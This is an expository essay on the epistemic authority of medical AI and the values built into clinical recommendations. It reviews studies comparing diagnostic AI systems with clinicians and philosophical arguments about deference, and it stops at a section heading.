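# The Epistemic Authority of AI in Medicine and the Declaration of Its Values

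## What clinical judgement, automated reasoning and epistemic authority are

An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than you are to answer a question that you have reason to defer to it about what to believe ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief). In medicine, doctors have usually filled that role. Computer systems now offer an alternative. Some estimate a risk from a few measurements, some sort photographs of the skin, and large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, answer medical questions in ordinary prose. This raises the questions of whether a machine's conclusion can deserve the same deference as a clinician's considered judgement, and how the people who rely on such a system should learn about the personal and cultural values that shape its output.

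A clinical recommendation contains both an estimate of what is true and a judgement about which outcomes matter and how much. This connects the two questions, although one seems to belong to the theory of knowledge and the other to ethics.

### The parts of a clinical decision

Suppose a woman shows her general practitioner (GP) a mole on her calf. The GP gathers information by asking whether it has grown or itches and by looking at it closely. The GP then estimates what is wrong. The mole is most likely harmless, but there is some chance of melanoma, a skin cancer that can kill. Next, someone has to weigh the possible outcomes. An urgent referral may catch a melanoma early, or it may lead to weeks of worry and a scar from removing a harmless mole. Finally, someone has to make the decision and answer for it if it turns out badly.

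Real consultations are less orderly than this division suggests. A GP who reaches a worrying estimate goes back to ask more questions, and "better safe than sorry" combines an estimate and a weighing. The division is still useful because different people or machines can do different parts, and skill at one part does not guarantee skill at the others.

This weighing mostly goes unspoken, but there is a public record of it for cancer referrals in England. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the National Health Service (NHS), built its guideline on suspected cancer around a threshold for risk, meaning the share of people with a given set of symptoms who turn out to have cancer. Few of the recommendations in the previous guideline corresponded to a risk below 5%. The group that wrote the new one wanted to catch more cancers, considered the financial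 cost and clinical drawbacks of referring more people, and settled on 3%, with some exceptions and a lower, unstated threshold for children. NICE has since described the figure as a consensus and the approach as pragmatic.

The biology of cancer does not determine the 3% referral threshold. On a simple expected-value calculation, a person who refers whenever the risk reaches 3% treats a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as a needless referral (97 divided by 3). Someone who dreaded biopsies more, or cancer less, would set a higher threshold even if they agreed on every probability.

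### What makes a judgement "considered"

A considered clinical judgement is a conclusion about a patient that a clinician reaches after gathering and weighing the evidence, and is ready to explain and revise. Popowicz (2021), in *Doctor Knows Best*, describes a consultation that fell short of this. He had inflamed scales spreading over his arms and suspected an allergy to his new foam mattress. His dermatologist first said "Perhaps", and a week later "Forget about the mattress", without giving a reason. The dermatologist may have been right, and may even have thought hard about it, but the patient could not tell. Popowicz also quotes David Sackett, a leading proponent of evidence-based medicine, who defined it as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in the care of individual patients. The dermatologist's verdict on the mattress was not explicit in this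 sense because it came without a reason.

Popowicz asks why anyone should defer to a doctor when evidence-based medicine ranks expert opinion at the bottom of its hierarchy of evidence, below systematic reviews, randomised trials and observational studies. A doctor's personal impression counts for little against a good trial on the general question of whether one drug works better than another. The doctor contributes more by fitting the general result to the patient. Anticoagulants, for instance, may do more harm than good to a patient with an irregular heartbeat and a high risk of bleeding, but may greatly help one with the same heartbeat, a high risk of stroke and a low risk of bleeding. A considered judgement includes this fitting and takes account of what the patient wants.

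Doctors often form hurried opinions, and a machine that improves on these may be well worth having. But patients defer to doctors because they assume the doctor has thought about their case. To deserve the same deference, a machine has to match the judgement of a doctor who has done so, and outperforming a tired doctor at the end of a shift would not show that it does. The standard is demanding for clinicians too, since a doctor who cannot say why the mattress is irrelevant has a weaker claim to deference than their professional status suggests.

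### How machines get from patient data to a conclusion

"Automated reasoning" here means any computation that takes information about a patient and produces a clinical conclusion. Computer scientists often use the term more narrowly, for machine proof in formal logic. A stethoscope does not qualify, because it only carries sounds to the ear and the doctor draws the conclusion. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) point out in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* that medical AI differs from such instruments because it carries out operations on the medical content itself.

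The oldest method is the **rule-based program**, in which people write "if this, then that" rules and the computer applies them. Primary Care Notebook's *NICE urgent referral guidance for suspected malignant melanoma* sets out a rule of this form that GPs already use on paper for moles. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour score two points each. A diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one point each. If the total is three or more, the GP urgently refers the patient to a specialist. A mole that has grown and now itches, for example, scores three. Anyone can trace how such a program reached its answer.

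The weights in a **statistical score** come from data. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, use the example of the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys work. Measuring filtration directly is laborious, so researchers used data from people who had been measured directly to fit an equation that estimates it from the level of creatinine (a waste product) in the blood and facts such as age and sex. People have to choose separately the cut-off at which the resulting number makes somebody eligible for a transplant or calls for a smaller dose of a drug.

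To build an **image classifier**, developers feed a large set of labelled images to a network of simple calculations and adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They don't write rules for recognising features such as an irregular border. The NHS uses one such product, DERM, for suspicious skin lesions, and NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes how it is used. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens on a smartphone and upload the image. A fixed algorithm returns one of seven labels, from melanoma to benign. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with the result and advice on what to do if things change. If it is cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case and decides what to do. Where a lesion has features of more than one type,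 the software assigns the more severe label, so the classification also reflects a preference for overestimating severity rather than underestimating it.

NICE allows this use for three years while the company collects more evidence, and asks for a professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin, for whom there is little data. NICE reviewed its recommendations in March 2026 and did not change them.

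**LLMs** reach a medical conclusion less directly. Yu and colleagues divide their training into two phases. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in large bodies of text. In fine-tuning, hired contractors write example answers for the model to imitate, and human raters rank its outputs; the developer uses the rankings to adjust the model towards answers that raters prefer. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. When a patient describes a mole to the finished model, it generates a reply piece by piece. Newer models often generate a long stretch of working first, and some can search for sources. The reply gives the estimate and the advice together, and it need not state a separate probability of melanoma or a cut-off unless somebody asks. Yu and colleagues note that, for most LLMs, nobody can map exactly how the query led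 to the response.

### What epistemic authority requires

The definition that Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies to machines comes from Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*. Put in plain terms, a source A is an epistemic authority for a person S, in a domain D, at a time t and for an epistemic goal G, when:

- A really is in a substantially better position than S, in that domain and at that time, to reach the goal;
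- because of this, A is able to help S reach it, and is prepared to do so;
- S believes all this of A, and the belief is true.

Each of the four relations affects whether a source is an authority. A dermatologist may be an authority on moles for the woman and for her GP, but probably not for another dermatologist, so it makes little sense to ask whether a system is an authority without asking for whom. The domain can be narrow. DERM, for example, is not suitable for lesions on the palms or soles, and it can identify only a few kinds of harmless lesion. Authority can also lapse over time. Jäger borrows the example of a sensible doctor who one day tells you to take 4,000 pills, at which point you should stop treating her as an authority. Finally, a source may serve one goal but not another, since a label reading "benign" may give the woman a true belief about her mole without improving her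 understanding of it.

The word "substantially" also matters. Jäger says that if one party is right 80% of the time and the other 78%, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second. The gap required depends on the circumstances, including the stakes. A system that narrowly outscores dermatologists on a test is therefore not an authority for them, though it may well be one for a patient who knows nothing about skin disease.

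Authority differs from expertise. On the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account, which both Jäger and Lange use, experts must know more about a field than most people do and also know a great deal in absolute terms. Authority only requires a sufficient advantage over the person who is asking. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish. A specialist who cannot or will not help the people who consult her is an expert but not, in Jäger's sense, their authority.

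Authority requires more than trust. Some philosophers define it by the follower's belief alone, which has the odd result that a convincing quack counts as an authority. Jäger's definition requires both a real advantage and recognition of it. Surveys showing that patients trust a chatbot therefore cannot establish its authority, and an excellent system that everybody ignores has only what Jäger calls de facto authority.

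Writers disagree about whether a machine can meet the definition at all. Jäger allows that we speak of instruments and theories as having authority, but thinks the authority of persons is arguably more fundamental, since people produce the instruments. Lange thinks some AI systems qualify, provided that authority rests on reliability and a better position and does not require beliefs or an intention to communicate. He adds that since such systems intuitively seem to serve as authorities already, we have reason to reject accounts that require beliefs. This argument will not persuade people who lack the intuition. Kerasidou and Kerasidou, for example, hold that medical AI should remain one of the doctor's tools. Writers also disagree about what deference involves, particularly whether an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons (the view called preemption) or be added to them.

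### Knowing and deciding

Epistemic authority concerns what to believe, while practical authority is the standing to decide what someone shall do. The two often go together. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who gets the power to give orders because she knows about fires. In medicine they are more sharply separated. The dermatologist knows far more about melanoma than the woman does, but may not remove the mole if she understands the risk and refuses. Popowicz accordingly denies that doctors have complete authority over final questions such as whether to undergo chemotherapy, although they can tell a patient when her reasoning is medically unsound. The patient also knows things that the doctor can learn only from her, such as what the symptom feels like and what she fears most.

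Similarly, accuracy about lesions might give DERM epistemic authority over what a lesion is, but it does not give the software standing to decide what happens to the patient. A patient whose lesion is labelled benign goes home because a health service has arranged for the label to have that effect. NICE requires informed consent before AI is used in a person's care, and states that its guidance does not override health professionals' responsibility to make decisions that suit the individual patient.

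Clinical ethics usually describes the considerations in such decisions with four principles. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979: autonomy (respecting the patient's choices), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly, including in the sharing of scarce care). With the mole, beneficence is a reason to refer the woman early, and nonmaleficence is a reason not to cut out something harmless. Respect for autonomy means she can refuse. Justice means considering other patients too, because only 6% of urgent skin referrals in the UK turn out to be cancer, and the rest take up appointments that people with painful conditions such as psoriasis are waiting for. The principles have no fixed ranking, so somebody has to weigh them when they conflict.

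Medical decision analysis, which dates from the 1950s, separates estimating outcomes from weighing them. It gives each outcome a probability, for how likely it is, and a utility, for how good or bad it would be. Yu and colleagues show why this separation matters with the case of a 14-year-old boy who is short but not extremely so, has no known medical cause for it, and might receive growth hormone. Part of the disagreement over treatment is factual, because experts differ on what hormone level counts as a deficiency. But even if everyone accepted the same forecast of his growth, his doctor might think two years of daily injections too much for little or no gain in height, while the boy might want them for the mere possibility of two extra centimetres, and his insurer might take a third view. A more accurate forecast would not settle this. An LLM asked about the boy will still have a default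 recommendation, and a family that follows it because the model is usually right about hormones also adopts a view of how much two extra centimetres matter.

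## How accurate machines and clinicians are, alone and together

On Jäger's definition, an authority must actually be substantially better placed than the person consulting it. Most of the evidence on whether medical AI systems meet this condition comes from comparing them with clinicians on cases where the correct answer is already known. Researchers have made such comparisons since the mid-twentieth century, and machines did well in them long before language models existed.

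### Comparisons before language models

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information already collected about a person. A clinician can weigh it in their head, or a clerk can put it into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) made the same comparison across 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly beat clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, clinicians clearly beat formulas in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close to a tie. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones.

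These studies tested only one step of a clinical decision. People still took the history, chose what to write down and decided which outcome was worth predicting.

In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a rule-based program that chose antibiotics for serious infections. It never entered routine use. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979) compared its prescriptions for ten meningitis patients with those of five specialists on the Stanford faculty and several less senior people. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing their source. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, against 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists. The experts rejected more than a third of even the best-rated specialist's prescriptions, which suggests that the right treatment was partly a matter of opinion.

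### Hard cases from a medical journal

Unlike Meehl's formulas, which relied on people to gather the information, Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has to request it. This layer of software around an LLM makes the model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests of little value, and one checks the work for errors. Microsoft published its latest results in *Science* in October 2026. The system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases, while generalist doctors correctly diagnosed 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

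*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how the contest works. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever, low blood oxygen and shadows on his lung images. The doctor or machine can then ask questions, order specific tests or give one final diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and answers only what it is asked. If the file has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper invents one that fits the rest of the case, because contestants in pilot runs had inferred from the reply "Not Available" that they were on the wrong track. Physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possibly problematic and judged that none gave away the diagnosis.

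A third model, the Judge, marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A 4 counts as correct and means that the core disease is right and treatment would be much the same, though some secondary detail may be missing. In the 2025 version the Judge ran on OpenAI's o3, which also powered the best MAI-DxO results, so it might have favoured them. But when physicians re-marked 112 diagnoses, half from the machine and half from doctors, they disagreed with the Judge on only five, and thought it too strict on four of those.

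The panel helped in the case of a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in all, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO considered from the start that he might have been poisoned in the hospital, asked whether he had swallowed any sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

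The doctors scored higher when they could consult references. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online source, partly because they might have found the published case. In the *Science* version, doctors could consult reference materials and averaged 36.1%. The ban may therefore account for a fair part of the original fourfold gap, although the two versions may also have differed in other ways. Doctors normally work with references, so the later figure is more useful, and even by that figure the machine was right more than twice as often.

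This is strong evidence about a narrow kind of case. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes these cases because they are difficult and instructive. None of the patients turns out to be healthy or to have a minor illness, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses serious disease in people who don't have it.

A system's false-alarm rate cannot be measured on a collection made up entirely of sick people, and it matters a great deal once healthy people are tested too. Suppose a system flags 95% of skin cancers and wrongly flags 20% of harmless lesions. If 6% of people on England's urgent skin pathway have cancer, then among 1,000 of them the system would flag 57 of the 60 with cancer and 188 of the 940 without it, so a flag would mean cancer about 23% of the time. If only two people in 1,000 had cancer, as might be the case in a general screening programme,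 the system would flag about 200 healthy people to find those two. A patient would therefore have far less reason to believe a flag from the same system in screening than on the urgent pathway.

The comparison is also limited because the physicians were generalists. Generalists would usually refer a patient with a baffling illness, and knowing when to refer is much of their skill. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists and teams normally handle such cases, and neither took part. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the system should be compared with one physician or with something like a whole hospital team. On this evidence, MAI-DxO may be an authority on rare and puzzling diseases for a GP working alone, but the evidence gives a rheumatologist no reason to defer to it about lupus.

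Most of the accuracy seems to come from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, UA.News reports, and the panel added about four points while cutting the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 a case. The newer GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5 on its own, at 72%, but reached nearly 87% with the panel, according to Inc. Russia. A hospital that has tested one version of a system therefore can't assume that an update will be as accurate.

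The models may also have memorised the cases, which are in print. Nori and colleagues held back 56 recent cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the rest. This check is weaker for newer models, whose training data may include the held-back cases.

### Emergency records and the question of the right answer

Emergency department cases are less selected, but still selected. IBTimes UK reports that on 325 emergency encounters, MAI-DxO was right 80.3% of the time and doctors with access to reference libraries were right 46.8% of the time. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that every patient in the set was admitted to hospital, had an identifiable complaint and left with a final diagnosis. The set excludes direct admissions to intensive care and everyone the department sent home, so it doesn't test the decision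 about who can safely go home, which is a large part of emergency medicine.

The answer key also contains errors. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13 (18%). It isn't clear how serious the errors were or how typical those 71 cases are. But if the unreviewed records had errors at a similar rate, a perfect diagnostician would be marked wrong almost a fifth of the time. Scores in the low eighties may then be close to the highest possible, which could be one reason why GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on these cases with or without the panel of virtual doctors.

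Nearly all studies that use hospital records treat as correct the diagnosis that other doctors settled on later, with more test results. If those doctors were wrong, the study counts a machine's correct diagnosis as an error and counts a repeat of the doctors' mistake as correct. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the profession's eventual judgement, so it would be difficult to show on this measure that a machine diagnosed better than the profession as a whole.

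In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the electronic records of 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave the model the text of each record as it stood at successive points in the visit. From the triage notes alone, the model reached the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians, as Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports. By admission to a ward, when the records contained much more, the model scored 81% and the physicians 79% and 70%, according to SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests*.

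Of the 76 patients, the model was right about roughly nine more than the better physician at triage, and one or two more at admission. Each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The model's advantage was clearest at triage, when the least information was available. This is encouraging because an early suggestion has the best chance of changing what happens next. The result is weaker evidence that the model is better than emergency doctors in general, because the comparison included only two.

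To check for bias, the researchers asked the physicians who scored the lists of diagnoses to guess which came from a colleague and which from the machine. Hindustan Times puts their correct guesses at 15% and 3%. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so they presumably declined to guess in most cases. Because they so rarely identified the source, they could hardly have favoured one side.

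KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes one patient in the study who had a blood clot in the lungs and got worse after first improving. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model instead pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and it was right. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, doubts that the model would have done so well with the records of somebody who had spent a month in hospital. The model worked from text alone, as did the two physicians it was compared with. The doctors treating the patients could also see how ill they looked, so the comparison left out one of doctors' usual advantages.

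Doctors scored much higher in a third comparison on emergency records than in Microsoft's test. Ferber and colleagues (2026) had a system built on GPT-4o and o1-preview work through simulated emergency visits. On 311 cases covering only eight diagnoses, the system was right 87.8% of the time and ten physicians 78.1%. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, includes the study in a table of eight recent comparisons. These physicians were probably not very different from those who scored 46.8% in Microsoft's test, but their tasks were different, so comparing percentages across studies is of little use.

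All three sets of records come from Beth Israel Deaconess, a teaching hospital in Boston. Microsoft and Ferber's team both drew their cases from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised records from the hospital, and Brodeur's team found its 76 patients there. Much of the evidence from real records therefore reflects one hospital's patients, doctors and note-taking habits.

### Consultations in writing

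Most medicine takes place outside emergency departments and starts with a conversation. Google adapted a language model, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), for such conversations. Tu and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and consult either AMIE or a primary care physician by text chat, without knowing which. AMIE's top diagnosis was right in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the physicians. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also lists two later trials. In one, Saab and colleagues (2026) let the actors send skin photographs, heart tracings and documents. The right diagnosis was among AMIE's first three suggestions in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for the physicians. In the other, Liévin and colleagues (2026) followed imaginary patients through several visits. Assessors judged 95% of AMIE's plans for the first visit appropriate, compared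 with 72% of the physicians' plans.

Text chat suits a language model but hampers doctors, who are used to being able to press on a sore abdomen or hear a patient hesitate. The physicians in these trials also had little practice with it. The results show that AMIE is good at consulting in writing, and they are relevant to the growing number of patients who consult that way. We do not know how much of its lead over the physicians would remain in person.

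A comparison from September 2026 comes closer to everyday illness but has more serious weaknesses. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a product called Doctorina on 150 invented Polish cases. They chose the mix of diseases to reflect what Polish health services most often record, so the cases are much more ordinary than a journal's puzzle cases. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the intended one in 82.0% of cases, compared with an average of 57.0% for eight physicians. Doctorina also scored higher on its proposed tests and treatments.

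Six of the nine authors work for A.I. Doctor Medical Assist, a company in Cyprus that appears to be Doctorina's maker. The eight physicians, three of them still in training, each worked through 30 cases in a single session of about six hours without reference materials. The markers could see which answers came from Doctorina. The product's development lead decided which two of its four runs were eligible, and the researchers used the eligible run with fewer technical failures for the main result. They also finalized the ranking of their outcomes by importance after the fact. Nkansah and colleagues disclose all this, and Doctorina led the physicians by a similar margin in the second eligible run. It would still be unwise to rely heavily on the 25-point figure until an independent team has repeated the test with blinded markers.

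The study is more informative about general-purpose models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, given only a one-line instruction to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient, scored 74.0%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 78.7%, too close to Doctorina's score to tell which is better. A patient with an ordinary subscription can therefore use a model that performs about as well on this test as a purpose-built medical product. These models have no connection with the company behind the study, but the physicians in the study took the test under the same unfavourable conditions.

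In both the Doctorina study and Microsoft's, another language model supplied the patient's answers. The Doctorina study used o3 for the patient, and Doctorina's "doctor" component was also configured to run on o3. Simulated patients answer truthfully, briefly and in complete sentences, whereas real patients can forget things, feel embarrassed, or wait until they are leaving to mention a symptom as important as chest pain. The next group of studies suggests how much this difference can matter.

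### Doctors and patients with a model at hand

In three randomised trials, the machine alone was more accurate than doctors, including those who used it. Goh and colleagues gave physicians written cases with or without GPT-4, first for diagnosis (2024) and then for decisions about treatment and further care (2025). McDuff and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to list up to ten possible diagnoses for published hard cases, with or without a medical model from Google. The figures are taken from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*.

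| Trial | What the score measures | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024) | Quality of diagnostic reasoning, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025) | Quality of management decisions, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025) | Right diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

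In the 2024 trial, using the model made almost no difference to doctors' scores, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than they did. The doctors may have ignored good suggestions, asked poor questions, or seen too little reason to change their minds. In the 2025 trial on management, doctors who used the model did as well as the model alone. So the gap between a model's accuracy and its user's is not fixed, and it may narrow with practice and better design. The models in these trials are also several generations old. More recently, *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model for rare diseases performed about as well as experienced physicians and consistently improved physicians' results when they used it.

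None of the three trials supports the common assumption that a doctor and a machine together will do better than either alone. They also don't show that machines should work without doctors, because five or six tidy written cases leave out most of what a doctor might catch, such as a patient who has misreported a dose.

Members of the public fared worse in a randomised trial of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, which Bean and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Each participant received a description of a medical problem and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would. Given the same scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the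 models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The machine's knowledge did not reach the participants. Some left out symptoms that mattered, and others could not tell the good suggestions in a reply from the bad ones. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, which failed to predict these difficulties, and this is a reason for caution about every result above in which a language model played the patient. Jäger requires an authority to be able to help the person reach the truth. A model that names the right condition 95% of the time when it works alone may still be unable to do that for most of the people who ask it. Newer models ask more questions before answering and might do better, but they would need to be tested with people.

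Even on their own, the models were worse at judging urgency than at identifying the disease. Another study in *Nature Medicine* that month, which SAN describes, found that ChatGPT underestimated how serious a patient's condition was in 52% of cases. In one scenario it advised a patient heading for a diabetic crisis or respiratory failure to monitor their condition at home. For someone deciding whether to go to hospital at night, the urgency of the condition matters more than its name.

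There are still few trials with live patients. The largest, reported by OpenAI and Penda Health in 2025, covered 39,849 visits to Penda's primary care clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an LLM that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, so it gave feedback only after they had done some thinking. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among these clinicians than among colleagues without the LLM. OpenAI supplied the model and took part in the study, and the reviewers judged the clinicians' notes, not how patients fared. Still, the study is evidence that a model can help clinicians with real patients.

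In October 2026 Google and Beth Israel published a study in *The Lancet* that tested AMIE with real patients instead of in simulation. According to Inc. Russia, patients talked with it at urgent care visits while doctors watched in real time. This supervision protects patients, but it also means that the study doesn't test AMIE on its own. Microsoft plans a trial at the same hospital in which consenting patients will interact with MAI-DxO alongside their usual care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This comparison can show how often the two agree. Researchers would have to let the system's advice affect care to learn whether patients live longer or suffer less when doctors follow it.

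### From an average to a patient

Even a reliable average accuracy may not apply to an individual patient. Yang and colleagues' rare-disease model ranked the correct disease first in 68% of 4,306 records from the hospitals that supplied its training data. It was right more than 80% of the time for rare tumours and rare rheumatic diseases, but 29% of the time for rare disorders of the immune system. A patient who doesn't know which disease she has can't tell which of these figures applies to her. She needs to know how accurate the system is for people with her symptoms, age and history, which studies seldom report.

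Accuracy also depends on how someone describes the case. When Yang and colleagues replaced the full text of the records with a standardised list of symptoms and signs, the same model's accuracy fell from 68% to 19%. A person who types three symptoms into a chat window may be giving a system something closer to that list than to a full record.

The same system can also give different answers to the same problem. Doctorina's two eligible runs were either both right or both wrong on the first diagnosis in 128 of the 150 cases. In the other 22, roughly one in seven, only one run was right. Physicians also varied in accuracy, and Doctorina's lead over individual physicians in the study ranged from about 7 to 47 points. A patient deciding whom to believe would therefore want to know how accurate her own physician is.

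Averages also hide differences by clinicians' level of expertise. Nkansah and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI did worse than expert physicians but showed no detectable difference from non-experts or from physicians overall. In that meta-analysis, 76% of the studies were rated at high risk of bias, and most of the models tested would now be out of date. The pattern is still consistent with the newer studies, most of which compared AI with generalists. Researchers have done much less to test whether current models beat specialists in their own fields.

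### The tasks the record covers

The evidence is strongest for diagnosing ill adults from written information in English. *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis in a study* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) describes six kinds of experiment that Brodeur and colleagues ran with hundreds of doctors. The AI model o1-preview matched or beat the doctors in most of them. It was already an old model by 2026, so it would be hard to argue that current systems are worse than a generalist at this task.

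Listing the possible diagnoses well may be a separate skill from picking the final one. Arya Rao and colleagues found that recent models were highly accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Yet o1-preview and AMIE did well at much the same task, and the way researchers score the lists may explain part of the discrepancy. Models that excel at exam questions can also do poorly at judging how much a new, conflicting finding should change an opinion, which McCoy and colleagues (2025) tested with 750 questions.

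There is less evidence on management decisions, meaning what to do next for a patient, than on diagnosis. In one of Brodeur's experiments, o1-preview scored 89% on these decisions and the doctors 34%, a larger gap than in diagnosis. But no later test result shows which management plan was right, so a panel of physicians has to decide what a good plan contains. In doing so, the panel also decides which outcomes are worth pursuing and what is worth giving up for them. A high score therefore means that the model's choices matched the panel's judgment.

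A correct diagnosis is also a poor predictor of a good plan for tests and treatment. In 23 of Doctorina's cases, the first diagnosis was correct but reviewers rated the proposed tests or treatment below good. In another 14, the first diagnosis was wrong but the plans for both tests and treatment were good. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 31 language models for harmful recommendations, using 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The worst model made recommendations that could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and scores on the usual medical benchmarks only moderately predicted which models were safe.

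Much of a clinician's work is rare or absent in these studies, including performing physical examinations, operating, managing long hospital stays, reassuring healthy people, and caring for patients near the end of life. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who had no part in the o1-preview study, told KIOS that the model was "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time". He thought the open question was how to use it in clinical work in ways that improve care.

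## Whether accuracy is enough without understanding and reasons

If a machine diagnoses more accurately than a doctor, the doctor seems to have good reason to follow it, even when nobody can explain how it reached its conclusion. Bjerring and Busch accept at least part of this in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, arguing that once AI systems surpass practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, practitioners will have a prima facie duty (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to align their verdicts with the machine's. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reject the inference. They think the aim of medicine is to find out why things happen as well as what is happening, and that a system which only predicts well cannot be an authority in it.

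### The argument from causes

Kerasidou and Kerasidou set aside whether a machine can understand anything, which Ferrario and colleagues (2024) deny, and ask what a machine can claim to know. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A doctor's epistemic authority comes from the method of inquiry that the doctor has mastered, and not from the doctor as an individual.
2. Medicine's method is to form hypotheses from theory and test them against experience, in order to find out what causes what.
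3. Machine learning has a different method. It starts from a mass of data, needs no hypothesis, and finds correlations that may hold only in the setting the data came from.
4. A machine-learning system therefore lacks the authority that medicine's method gives to doctors, and should remain one of their tools.

The opening premise comes from Popowicz, who bases a doctor's authority on know-how. A doctor can carry out a kind of inquiry that the patient can't, and has the evidence it requires. The doctor can therefore tell the patient what counts as a good reason, how strong the evidence is and how to find out more. Popowicz's dermatologist could have used this authority to explain whether a new mattress was a good reason to suspect an allergy, instead of just telling him to forget it.

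Popowicz says that a practice gives an opinion authority if it really is a good way of getting to the truth, and more than one practice might be. This account of authority doesn't mention causes, so the conclusion needs a further premise, that a record of correct predictions is the wrong kind of basis for belief. Kerasidou and Kerasidou take this premise from the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who argues that accepting something merely because it works may be reasonable on practical grounds but not on epistemic ones.

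This seems mistaken for diagnosis. If 95 of every 100 lesions that a system labels as melanoma are melanoma, the label is evidence that the next lesion it labels this way is melanoma too. That evidence is a reason to believe the diagnosis because it is probably true, whether or not believing it is convenient.

The two methods also differ less than the argument requires. Kerasidou and Kerasidou cite a description in which traditional science aims at infallible knowledge and data science at fallible, statistical knowledge. But clinical trials also produce fallible statistics. Kerasidou and Kerasidou note that evidence-based medicine, which they treat as the current form of medicine's method, puts reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom of its hierarchy, alongside intuition. The profession already gives more weight to a trial showing that a drug works than to a good theory of why it should.

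### Lithium and the reliable black box

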